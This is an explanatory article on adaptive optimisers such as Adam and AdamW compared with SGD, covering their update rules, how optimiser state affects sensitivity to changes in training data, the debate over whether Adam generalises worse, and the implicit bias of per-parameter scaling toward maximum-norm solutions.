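# Adaptive optimisers and the sensitivity of trained models to changes in training data

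## What is an adaptive optimiser, and what does sensitivity to training data mean?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers to make the function do well on a set of examples. A loss function measures how poorly the network does on an example, so a worse output has a higher loss. Each training step uses a small group of examples, called a batch, to compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. The optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights.

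Most large language models are trained with Adam or a close variant. These optimisers are adaptive, which means they give each parameter its own step size, computed from the gradients of earlier batches. Because those gradients depend on the training examples, an example can affect the model both through the step taken on its own batch and through the step sizes used for later batches. Sensitivity to training data is how much the finished model would differ if some of the examples had been missing, different or in another order.

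### The update rules

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest rule. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient on the batch at step $t$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that the developer chooses:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

The same $\eta$ applies to every parameter, so a parameter with twice the gradient moves twice as far.

SGD with momentum puts a running sum $b$ of past gradients in place of the current one. In the classic form, which *The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training* (2020) sets out, the rule is

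$$b_t = \mu\, b_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, b_t$$

The coefficient $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives a typical value of 0.9. If the gradient stays the same for many steps, $b$ grows to $1/(1-\mu)$ times that gradient, or ten times when $\mu$ is 0.9. Gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel. The paper multiplies each gradient by the learning rate $\eta$ before adding it to the sum, while the form above multiplies afterwards. The two forms are equivalent if $\eta$ is constant, but differ once it changes during training. In both, all parameters share one learning rate, so momentum alone does not make an optimiser adaptive.

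Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running record, this time of squared gradients. The record of the gradients themselves is

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1}$$

and the record of their squares is

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1}$$

Adam then rescales both records and uses them to update the weights:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

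Every operation acts on each parameter separately. The first moment $m$ is a moving average of the gradient and acts roughly like momentum. The second moment $v$ is a moving average of the squared gradient, and dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ gives each parameter its own step size. Kingma and Ba suggest $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

The two betas set how long past gradients influence each average. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) converts them into half-lives. At 0.9, the weight of a past gradient in the average halves about every 6.6 steps, and at 0.999, about every 693. The hats mark a correction that matters early in training. Both averages start at zero, so after one step $m$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v$ is a thousandth of its square. The divisors undo this shrinkage. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps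 the division from producing very large values when $v$ is close to zero.

AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, the habit of pulling all weights a little towards zero at each step so that they do not grow without need. An older way to get this pull is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Under plain SGD the two are the same thing once the developer rescales the penalty by the learning rate. Under Adam they differ, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved, because the penalty's gradient goes into $m$ and $v$ with everything else, and Adam then divides it by $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Weights with a history of large gradients get a weaker pull. AdamW keeps the decay outside the division:

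$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight decay, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value in language-model training. The product $\eta\lambda$ follows *AdamW* as implemented in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula does not multiply $\lambda$ by the base learning rate, so the effect of a reported value of 0.1 depends on which convention was used. At $\eta = 0.001$, it shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step in PyTorch and by 10% per step in the original formula.

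### Two parameters, one step

If two parameters have gradients of 1 and 0.001 on the first batch and the learning rate is 0.001, SGD moves the first parameter by 0.001 and the second by 0.000001. The updates differ by the same factor of 1,000 as the gradients.

For Adam's first step, the correction gives $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1 for any positive gradient, apart from the effect of the tiny $\epsilon$. Adam moves the first parameter by 0.001 and the second by 0.00099999. Multiplying the loss by a thousand would barely change these steps, but it would make SGD's steps a thousand times larger.

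Later steps depend on how consistent the gradients are. Suppose the first parameter's gradient then alternates between 1 and −1 while the second's stays at 0.001. The first parameter's $\hat v$ stays near 1, but its $\hat m$ settles at about 0.05 in magnitude because the positive and negative gradients largely cancel, so Adam moves it by only about 0.00005 per step. The second parameter still moves by 0.001 per step, about nineteen times as far, even though its gradient is much smaller.

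Kingma and Ba call $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio, which they admit slightly abuses the term, and show that it usually keeps the step at or below the learning rate. The exception is a parameter whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step. When a batch then gives it a nonzero gradient, the step can reach $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate, which is about 3.2 times at the default settings. The size of that gradient has little effect on the step, as long as it is well above $\epsilon$. This matters for sensitivity to data because, under Adam, the only example that uses a parameter can move it further than a common example moves a frequently used parameter.

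### Why the weights are only part of the state

Under plain SGD, the current weights and the next batch determine the next weights, but under Adam the next weights also depend on past gradients. Suppose two checkpoints (saved copies of a model in mid-training) have identical weights. For one of these weights, the next batch brings $\hat m$ to 0.001 in both checkpoints, but $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.001 in the first, where past gradients were small, and 0.1 in the second, where they were large. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight moves by 0.001 in the first checkpoint and by 0.00001 in the second.

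Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, define the state of an AdamW run as the triple $(\theta, m, v)$. That triple, the batch and the optimiser's settings determine the next triple. The settings must include the step count, since the bias correction and usually the learning rate depend on it. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) describes the update as Markovian when the state includes the moments and the step count, which means that earlier states have no further effect once the current one is known. Without the moments and the step count, the path of the weights depends on history. When Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, exchanged only $v$ between small networks and left their weights unchanged, the exchange reversed which kind of network changed more over the next ten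 updates.

PyTorch's tutorial on saving models tells users who want to resume training to save the optimiser's state along with the weights. The two moments together take up twice as much space as the weights. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that a run resumed without them can show large spikes or noisy updates. For exact resumption, *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) also lists the state of the random-number generators and the sequence of examples.

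### Changing the data and measuring the effect

Three kinds of change to the training data matter here: removing one or more examples, replacing one example with another, and reordering the examples. Replacement keeps the size of the data set and the batch boundaries the same. Reordering has an effect because each batch's gradient depends on the current weights, so training on batch A and then batch B generally produces different weights from training on B and then A. Under Adam, the moments also depend on the order.

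An example can be removed from the training data in more than one way. If it was in a batch of 32, the experimenter can average over the remaining 31 examples, or leave its place empty and still divide by 32. If the later examples all move up one place, every subsequent batch changes, so an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the missing example alone has to keep the others in their original batches.

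The effect can appear in a model's parameters, its individual outputs or its average performance. Parameter change is usually measured as the distance between the two models' weights divided by the size of one set of weights. Individual outputs can be compared by checking whether the two models give the same answer to the same question, or rank the same token (the unit of text that a language model predicts) first. Average performance is the mean loss or the accuracy over a test set.

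None of these can stand in for the others. Exchange two hidden units of a network together with all their connections, and the weights differ while every output stays the same. In the other direction, a tiny change of weights can tip an answer that was close to a tie. Averages hide such tipping particularly well. Let two models answer 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
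|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 65 | 15 |
| Model A wrong | 15 | 5 |

Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but they disagree on at least 30 questions, and on more if they give different wrong answers to the last five. At this accuracy, the number of questions that exactly one model gets right could be anywhere from 0 to 40. Mean loss can be just as uninformative. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in one place and rises from 0.49 to 0.51 in another, the first choice may change in both places while the mean loss stays the same. Liu and colleagues found language models with almost equal loss that differed on many first choices.

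### Paired runs and seeds

Two training runs on exactly the same data usually produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. A program generates these random choices from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. If someone retrains a model without a certain document under a new seed and the model gives a different answer, they have learned very little about the document's effect, because the new seed may have caused the change.

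The remedy is to compare two runs that differ in only one controlled way. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe a version that starts in mid-training. The experimenter trains to some step, copies the complete training state into two branches, makes the change in one, and trains both on the same recorded batches for a set window, so that any difference at the end comes from the change. They advise repeating this with at least five seeds on small and medium tasks and three on compute-heavy ones, and reporting the mean paired difference with its uncertainty.

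Two training runs with the same seed can still differ by more than the removed example. A program that shuffles 1,000 examples with seed 7 will generally produce an unrelated order when it shuffles 999 with the same seed. The experiment then measures the combined effect of removing one example and reordering the rest. Keeping the original list and blanking the removed example's slot avoids this. Some hardware operations also return slightly different results each time they are executed, so a careful experimenter also compares two supposedly identical runs to see how far they drift apart when nothing is changed.

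The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.10 and a test loss of 0.35 has a gap of 0.25. Because the gap is an average, models with the same gap can differ in their individual answers as much as models with the same accuracy can.

Rank correlation measures how well a prediction gets an order right. Suppose a method predicts which of four groups of documents would change a model's answer most if the developer removed them, and retraining then gives the true order. Spearman's version of the measure is

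$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and the true rank of group $i$, and $n$ is the number of groups. A perfect prediction scores 1, a fully reversed one −1, and unrelated orders score around 0. If the method has the two middle groups the wrong way round, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Sizes play no part in it. A method whose predicted effects are all ten times too small still scores 1.

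### What depends on it

Developers may need to know what a change in the data would do, for example when a copyright holder wants a book taken out or some of the examples turn out to be wrong. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without a given example and measure the change in its output, which is called the leave-one-out effect. Retraining a large model every time takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from the original training run, which is called data attribution. They have to account for the optimiser when they do this. In the two-parameter example, a method that treated Adam's first step as a step of SGD would estimate the second parameter's movement at a thousandth of its true size.

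Auditors, who examine a finished model to establish what it does and why, face a related difficulty. An auditor who says that a model gives an answer because of certain documents is making a claim about a second run without those documents, which nobody has carried out. If a new seed alone would have changed the answer, the claim may be true of this model but not of the next one the developer trains by the same recipe. An auditor who receives the weights without $m$ and $v$ also cannot continue the original run exactly to check. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis want developers to log the order of the examples and checksums of the optimiser's state for reasons like this.

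A developer deciding whether to license another data set may only need to know how it affects average loss. But an auditor worried about one dangerous answer has to check that answer directly, preferably in more than one training run, because the answer can change while average loss stays stable.

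## Do models trained with Adam generalise worse than models trained with SGD?

In the late 2010s, many machine-learning researchers believed that Adam trains models faster than SGD but that the resulting models generalise worse. Much of the support for the belief about generalisation came from a single 2017 paper. Later work found that the difference in test performance often disappears when researchers tune both optimisers carefully, and that Adam tends to do better than SGD in language modelling at large batch sizes.

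Part of the disagreement arises because "generalises worse" can mean either a wider gap between training and test loss or a higher test loss. Suppose that after the same number of steps one model has a training loss of 0.30 and a test loss of 0.40, while another has 0.10 and 0.35. The second model has the wider gap, 0.25 against 0.10, but it also does better on new data. Its optimiser may have made more progress in the same number of steps, and the first model might catch up in a longer run, in which case the two optimisers would differ in training speed. They differ in generalisation itself if their models fit the training data equally well and one still does worse on new data.

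### A problem on which Adam fails

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues constructed a classification problem with a large gap of the second kind. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, and positive labels are somewhat more common. The model computes a weighted sum of an example's features and predicts the label from the sign of that sum. Training minimises the squared difference between the sums and the labels.

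The first feature of each example equals its label, so a model could classify every example correctly from that feature alone. The second and third features always equal 1, so they carry no information about the label. Each example also has private features, which equal 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one private feature and a negative example has five. Since there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly.

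With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples and all weights starting at zero, the first gradient for each weight is, apart from its sign, the sum of feature times label over all examples. This sum is 100 for the informative feature, 20 for each constant feature, and 1 or −1 for each private feature. In the first step, gradient descent therefore moves the informative weight 100 times as far as a private one, whereas Adam moves all the weights by the same amount.

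In most problems, later gradients would correct such a first step. Here, Adam's step brings the totals for all 100 examples closer to their labels by the same proportion, so the next gradient has the same pattern as the first and Adam continues in the same direction. It stops when every weight in use is 0.25 or −0.25 and the model fits the training set perfectly.

SGD also fits the training set perfectly, but it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That solution is a weighted sum of the training examples, with one coefficient $a$ for the positive examples and another, $c$, for the negative ones. The condition that every total must equal its label gives

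$$181a + 40c = 1, \qquad 60a + 125c = -1$$

so $a$ is about 0.008 and $c$ about −0.012. (The general formula in Wilson and colleagues' appendix would put 123 in place of 125. This seems to be a slip, and it hardly changes the weights.) The two solutions compare as follows:

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the informative feature | 0.966 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 0.013 | 0.25 |
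| Weight of a positive example's private feature | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Weight of a negative example's private feature | −0.012 | −0.25 |
| Total for a new positive example | 0.992 | 0.75 |
| Total for a new negative example | −0.940 | 0.25 |

A new example has none of the private features seen in training, so only the first three weights affect its prediction. In the model trained with Adam, the two constant features together outweigh the informative one, so the model labels every new example positive. Its error rate equals the share of negative examples, which can be arbitrarily close to one half. The model trained with SGD makes no errors. Wilson and colleagues prove that AdaGrad and RMSProp, two older adaptive optimisers that also divide by a record of squared gradients, fail in the same way.

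The problem also shows how strongly a training example can affect the model's prediction for that example. Removing one negative example and retraining with Adam changes the example's total from −1 to 0.25, which flips its predicted label. With SGD, the total only changes from −1 to about −0.94.

The proof assumes that Adam's denominator omits the constant $\epsilon$ and that every step uses the gradient on the whole training set. Both assumptions matter for the later debate.

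### The 2017 experiments

Wilson and colleagues also compared the optimisers on four practical tasks, running each experiment from five random starts. They tuned the learning rate and how it decays during training, and left the other settings at their defaults. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive optimiser.

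The gaps on language tasks were often smaller. In one test of parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), SGD scored 91.24 out of 100 and Adam 91.11. Adam reached its best score after 6 epochs (passes through the training data). SGD took 18 epochs to match that score and 31 to reach its own best. On a model that predicts the text of *War and Peace* letter by letter, RMSProp performed nearly as well as SGD.

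The CIFAR-10 results are the most striking, but they are weak evidence about generalisation because by epoch 100 the adaptive optimisers were also behind on the training set. A second parsing task provides stronger evidence, since Adam was among the best optimisers on the training data but did worst on held-out data. Wilson and colleagues therefore did find a generalisation gap, though only under their own choice of which settings to tune.

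### Does tuning remove the gap?

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, objected to that choice. They argued that a fully tuned Adam should never do worse than SGD with momentum, because Adam contains it as a limiting case. The constant $\epsilon$ is normally tiny, but nothing prevents a developer from making it very large. It then swamps $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and all parameters have practically the same divisor:

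$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\hat m_t$$

For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1,000 and no gradient is larger than 1, Adam's divisors all lie between 1,000 and 1,001. Once the bias correction has faded, Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 1,000 takes almost the same steps as momentum SGD with a coefficient of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. A thorough enough search over Adam's settings will therefore find something at least as good as the best momentum SGD.

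Choi and colleagues tested whether a search of realistic size could find settings at which a more general optimiser matches its special case. They used image and language tasks, with between 10 and 100 trials per optimiser depending on the task. The more general optimiser never did worse than its special case by more than the margin of error. They also reran Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, the adaptive optimisers had higher test error, as before. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimisers had nearly the same test error.

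This doesn't fully rule out per-parameter step sizes as a cause of worse generalisation. With a huge $\epsilon$, Adam is hardly adaptive, so a good result at that setting is effectively a good result for momentum SGD. Choi and colleagues got their best accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, using NAdam, a variant of Adam, with $\epsilon = 9475$. It reached 77.1%, compared with 76.5% for momentum SGD in earlier published work. The argument about limiting cases provides no guarantee for a developer who leaves $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, which is very common.

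Another of their CIFAR-10 results is better evidence for Adam itself. In their own training set-up, searching more widely over the learning-rate schedule was enough to bring all the optimisers to the same test error, within the margin of error. At least on that task, the original gap seems to have come from the schedule rather than from adaptivity.

The choice of optimiser did make a clear difference to training speed on a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Adam reached a target loss in 60% of the steps that momentum SGD needed, and it matched plain SGD's final result in 25% of the steps that plain SGD took.

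### Weight decay

Loshchilov and Hutter had already found another reason for Adam's poor results on images, which is how it rescales an L2 penalty. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Adam's best results with the penalty were about as good as its best results without it, whereas SGD benefited from the penalty. Comparisons that used an L2 penalty with both optimisers were therefore regularising SGD effectively but had largely failed to regularise Adam.

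AdamW's test error was 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with reduced images. AdamW also reached a lower training loss, but when Loshchilov and Hutter compared models at similar training losses, AdamW still had the lower test error. The two adaptive optimisers therefore generalised differently, although they differ only in how they apply weight decay.

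On CIFAR-10, the change closed most of the gap between Adam and SGD in the longest runs. On the reduced ImageNet, Adam with the change performed about as well as SGD.

### Batch size and test error

Wilson and colleagues' proof uses the full training set at every step, but in practice developers train on small batches. In the problem they study, batch size makes little difference to the solution SGD finds. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* that with Adam, batch size can determine whether the model generalises at all.

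The analysis uses artificial images made of two patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class and is the same in every image of that class. The other contains random noise specific to the image, plus a faint copy of the feature with its sign reversed. A two-layer convolutional network (a simple version of the networks commonly used for images) can fit the training labels either by learning the feature or by memorising the noise.

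When each batch contains a fixed fraction of the whole training set, Adam reaches zero training error, but its test error is about one half or higher, which is no better than guessing. With small enough batches, it also reaches zero training error, and its test error is close to zero. Tang and colleagues prove similar results for AdamW.

The explanation is that Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient is. When batches are large, most images are present at nearly every step, so the weights that respond to their noise move just as often. Because the noise in an image affects many weights and the feature affects only one, the network memorises the noise faster than it learns the feature.

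With small batches, the feature is still present at every step, but the noise of any one image appears only once per epoch. Between appearances, that image's gradient fades from Adam's running averages, and the main gradient left on the weights that memorised the noise is the small one from the L2 penalty. Adam scales this gradient up to a full-sized step, which removes the memorised noise.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real photographs when they trained the standard networks VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, choosing the best of three learning rates. Test error rose sharply for both Adam and AdamW once the batch size passed a threshold. At a batch size of 16, Adam's error jumped when weight decay exceeded 0.05, while AdamW still worked well at 0.5.

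These experiments compare Adam with itself at different batch sizes, so they can't show whether small-batch Adam matches SGD. The theory also covers only two-layer networks, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern image networks do well with large batches, contrary to what it predicts. Still, the result weakens any general conclusion from Wilson and colleagues' construction, because a failure of full-batch Adam doesn't necessarily happen with the small batches that people often use.

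### Batch size and training speed

Batch size also affects which optimiser reaches the lower training loss. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers and at least one other type of network on each of four kinds of data (text, images, DNA sequences and graphs). They tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers at every batch size, kept the number of training examples fixed, and compared the final training losses.

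As the batch size grew, the advantage shifted from SGD towards Adam. The batch size at which they performed equally well depended on the data and the network. For a language model with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens with a batch size of 1,024, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. The gap did not depend on attention, which a Transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced attention with a type of convolution, SGD's loss was still about 10% higher than Adam's.

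The results were different for images, where a Transformer did not always train better with Adam. On ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, SGD could reach a lower loss than Adam even with a vision Transformer. Adam gained the advantage on image data only at much larger batch sizes, whichever network was used.

Two design choices limit these results. Zhang and colleagues gave Adam's two averages the same decay rate to keep the search manageable, but separate rates bring Adam closer to SGD at batch sizes close to 1. Their main experiments also leave out weight decay.

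Whether a lower training loss means a better model depends on how often training repeats its data. Large language models train on most of their text about once, so each batch is new to the model and the training loss is almost the same as a test loss. In this setting, an optimiser that trains faster also produces a model that does better on new text, for the same amount of data. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between Adam and SGD persists throughout training. When a large network passes over the same data many times, both optimisers can bring the training loss close to zero, and the gap between them shrinks. Any difference in test error must then come from which solution each optimiser reached.

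Tang and colleagues' results favour small batches for Adam, while Zhang and colleagues found Adam's advantage at large ones. These results don't conflict, because Tang and colleagues measured test error after many passes over the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how far each optimiser lowers training loss with a fixed number of examples.

### Fine-tuning on very few images

A much larger gap appears in work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on 1 to 16 labelled images per class. They used 11 datasets, three versions of the model and three random seeds. Every run used 30 epochs and a learning rate of 0.0001, regardless of the optimiser.

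SGD had higher average accuracy than Adam for every version of CLIP and every number of images. With the fewest images, Adam often left CLIP far less accurate than before fine-tuning. SGD with momentum performed as well as plain SGD, which suggests that Adam's lower accuracy comes from its second moment rather than its first.

Mrabah and colleagues argue that a handful of images is too few to estimate the second moment. With one image per class, their estimate was smaller than the full training set would have given, which made the scaled update about three times too long. A threefold error seems too small to explain the collapse. Relative to the size of the weights, Adam's first step was between 82 and 213 times as large as SGD's. As the two-parameter example showed, Adam's first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate, whether the batch comes from a few images or from the full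 dataset, so a poor estimate of the second moment can't be why this step is so large.

The shared learning rate is a more likely reason, because the same rate can produce steps of very different sizes under the two optimisers. When Wilson and colleagues tuned learning rates on CIFAR-10, the best value was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam, a ratio of more than 1,600.

Mrabah and colleagues' own control experiment supports the same conclusion. They reduced Adam's learning rate to make its first step the same size as SGD's, and changed nothing else. Adam's mean accuracy across six datasets rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. Lower learning rates also restored Adam's accuracy, as did warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. These figures come from 30-epoch runs, and the accuracy might not hold in longer ones.

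SGD does have a practical advantage. On the two datasets where Mrabah and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.01 and 0.00001, SGD's accuracy depended less on the rate and on the length of training. This is useful to someone with one labelled image per class, who has almost no data to spare for tuning.

### Does the gap change with more data?

A difference between optimisers at one dataset size could grow or disappear at another. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, studied this in a model with a single layer, which learns to reproduce labels from a second, fixed layer. Every batch consists of new examples. For each number of examples $D$, they searched for the learning rate and batch size that gave the lowest test loss. The lowest loss $L^*$ followed the same power law for SGD and for Adam:

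$$L^*(D) \propto D^{-0.341}$$

The measured exponent is close to the theoretical prediction of one third, so eight times as much data roughly halves the loss with either optimiser.

Adam and SGD reduce the loss differently within a single run. Lee and colleagues split the loss into one part that falls as the weights grow and the model becomes more confident, and another that depends on how well the weights line up with those of the fixed layer. Under SGD, both parts fall at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33 in the number of steps. Under Adam, the exponents are 0.48 and 0.08, so the first part falls faster than under SGD and the second much more slowly.

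SGD's best learning rate hardly changes with the amount of data, while Adam's falls by a factor of about 1.8 each time the data grows tenfold. In this model, tuning both optimisers on a small dataset and then keeping those settings for a large one puts Adam at a disadvantage.

Equal exponents don't imply equal losses, since the constant in front of the power law can differ between optimisers. If that constant were 10% lower for one of them, the other would need about 37% more data to match it at any size. The model also never sees an example twice, so it can't memorise a training set over many passes. The finding is therefore more relevant to language model training than to the 2017 image experiments.

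### When does the choice of optimiser matter?

For image classification with many passes over the data, Wilson and colleagues' warning was sound for Adam as people often used it at the time, with an L2 penalty, a default $\epsilon$ and little tuning beyond the learning rate. It applies much less to AdamW with a well-chosen schedule. Choi and colleagues are right that a developer who can run tens of trials has little reason to expect a worse result from Adam, although the best settings may make Adam behave much like momentum SGD.

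For language models trained on fresh text in large batches, the evidence favours Adam, though its advantage is mostly speed. SGD is a serious alternative when batches are small. When fine-tuning on a few examples, comparing the two optimisers at the same learning rate gives little evidence about generalisation, and a developer should first check how far each one moves the weights on its first step.

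## What kind of solution does per-parameter scaling favour?

A large network can often fit its training data perfectly with many different settings of its weights. The training loss is the same for all of them, so the optimiser affects which one training reaches. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to reach one kind of solution its implicit bias.

In Wilson and colleagues' classification problem, SGD reached the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adam's solution, with every weight in use at 0.25 or −0.25, keeps the largest weight, ignoring sign, as small as a perfect fit allows. A positive example has four features equal to 1, and a perfect fit requires their weights to add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or more.

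### The largest margin

Theorists have proved a similar contrast for the same type of classifier trained with the logistic loss. For an example $x$ with label $y$, this loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and the score $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features.

The data are linearly separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Doubling such a $w$ always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. The predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, and implicit bias concerns the direction it approaches. To compare directions, theorists use the margin:

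$$\gamma(w) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|}$$

The numerator is the smallest score in favour of the correct label, and dividing by the size of $w$ stops larger weights from raising the margin. That size can be the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights, or the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute weight.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that Adam approaches the direction with the largest maximum-norm margin if it uses the full training set at every step and omits $\epsilon$.

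The difference comes from how each method distributes a step across the weights. Among small steps of a given Euclidean length, one along the negative gradient lowers the loss most. When gradients are steady, Adam changes all weights by nearly equal amounts, which lowers the loss most among steps that change no weight by more than the learning rate.

With either norm, only the examples with the smallest margin determine the final direction. If there is a single best direction, removing an example with a larger margin doesn't change it.

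### One data point

The two solutions can respond very differently to a small change in the data. Suppose the training set contains one example, at (3, 0.1), with label 1. The largest Euclidean margin is in the direction of the example itself. For the maximum norm, let both weights range between −1 and 1. The score $3w_1 + 0.1w_2$ is then highest at (1, 1). Now move the example slightly, to (3, −0.1):

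| | Example at (3, 0.1) | Example at (3, −0.1) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction with the largest Euclidean margin | (3, 0.1) | (3, −0.1) | about 4° |
| Direction with the largest maximum-norm margin | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° |

The second feature is tiny, but its sign determines the sign of a full-sized weight. Adam without $\epsilon$ behaves this way from the first step. If both weights start at zero, they move equally far at every step, because the ratio of $\hat m$ to $\sqrt{\hat v}$ has the same size for both.

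The effect of the turn depends on the inputs the model later receives. The classifier (1, 1) still labels the moved example correctly, with a score of 2.9. But if new inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the two maximum-norm classifiers disagree on half of them, while the two Euclidean classifiers disagree on only about 2%.

The example doesn't show that Adam is more sensitive to data in general. If the point moves from (3, 0.1) to (0.1, 3) instead, the Euclidean solution turns by 86° while the maximum-norm solution stays at (1, 1). With one training example, the maximum-norm solution depends only on the signs of the features, so it stays the same under most changes and jumps when a feature crosses zero.

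In practice, $\epsilon$ also makes the jump smaller. If the second feature is only $10^{-9}$, its gradient is well below the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, and Adam's first step moves the second weight about a twentieth as far as the first. With many examples, a small change to one may leave the signs of the overall gradient unchanged.

### How long the maximum-norm solution lasts

The result for Adam assumes that $\epsilon$ is zero. With any positive $\epsilon$, Adam eventually approaches the Euclidean solution instead. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink until $\epsilon$ dominates the divisor, and the steps become proportional to the gradient.

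Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes when the learning rate decays in proportion to $t^{-a}$, where $t$ is the step number. For $a$ between 1/3 and 1, the steps become gradient-like after a number of steps of the order of

$$\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

Reaching a fixed Euclidean margin that no maximum-norm solution attains takes about $\epsilon^{-c/(1-a)}$ steps, where $c$ is positive but not known exactly. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $a = 1/2$, this is $10^{16c}$, which would be a hundred million if $c$ were 0.5. For the same values, the first expression is about 340, leaving aside a constant factor.

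The delay arises because the weights are already large when the steps start to behave differently. A long weight vector has to move a distance comparable to its length before its direction changes noticeably. Since the gradients are tiny by then, the distance the weights travel grows only with the logarithm of the summed learning rates.

Fan and Szepesvári also trained classifiers on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features. At the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, $10^{-11}$, about 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin between the maximum-norm and Euclidean solutions remained when Adam's steps became almost proportional to the gradient. A developer who stops training at a realistic point may therefore get a nearly maximum-norm solution, even though the theoretical limit is Euclidean.

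### Small batches and weight decay

Small batches can remove the maximum-norm bias much sooner. Suppose two training examples give one weight gradients of 1 and −0.9, and both give another weight a gradient of 0.05. The average gradient is 0.05 for both weights, so full-batch Adam moves them equally far. With one example per batch, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is about 0.95 for the first weight and 0.05 for the second, if the running average of squared gradients covers many steps. The first weight therefore moves about a nineteenth as far as the second overall.

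Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied this case in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, with Adam taking the examples one by one in a fixed order and $\epsilon$ set to zero. They constructed datasets in which each example's features all have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Each example then adds the same amount to every weight's $v$, so all weights have the same divisor and Adam's per-parameter scaling disappears. Baek and colleagues prove that per-sample Adam approaches the Euclidean solution on such data if the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays at a suitable rate. Full-batch Adam approaches the maximum-norm solution on the same data.

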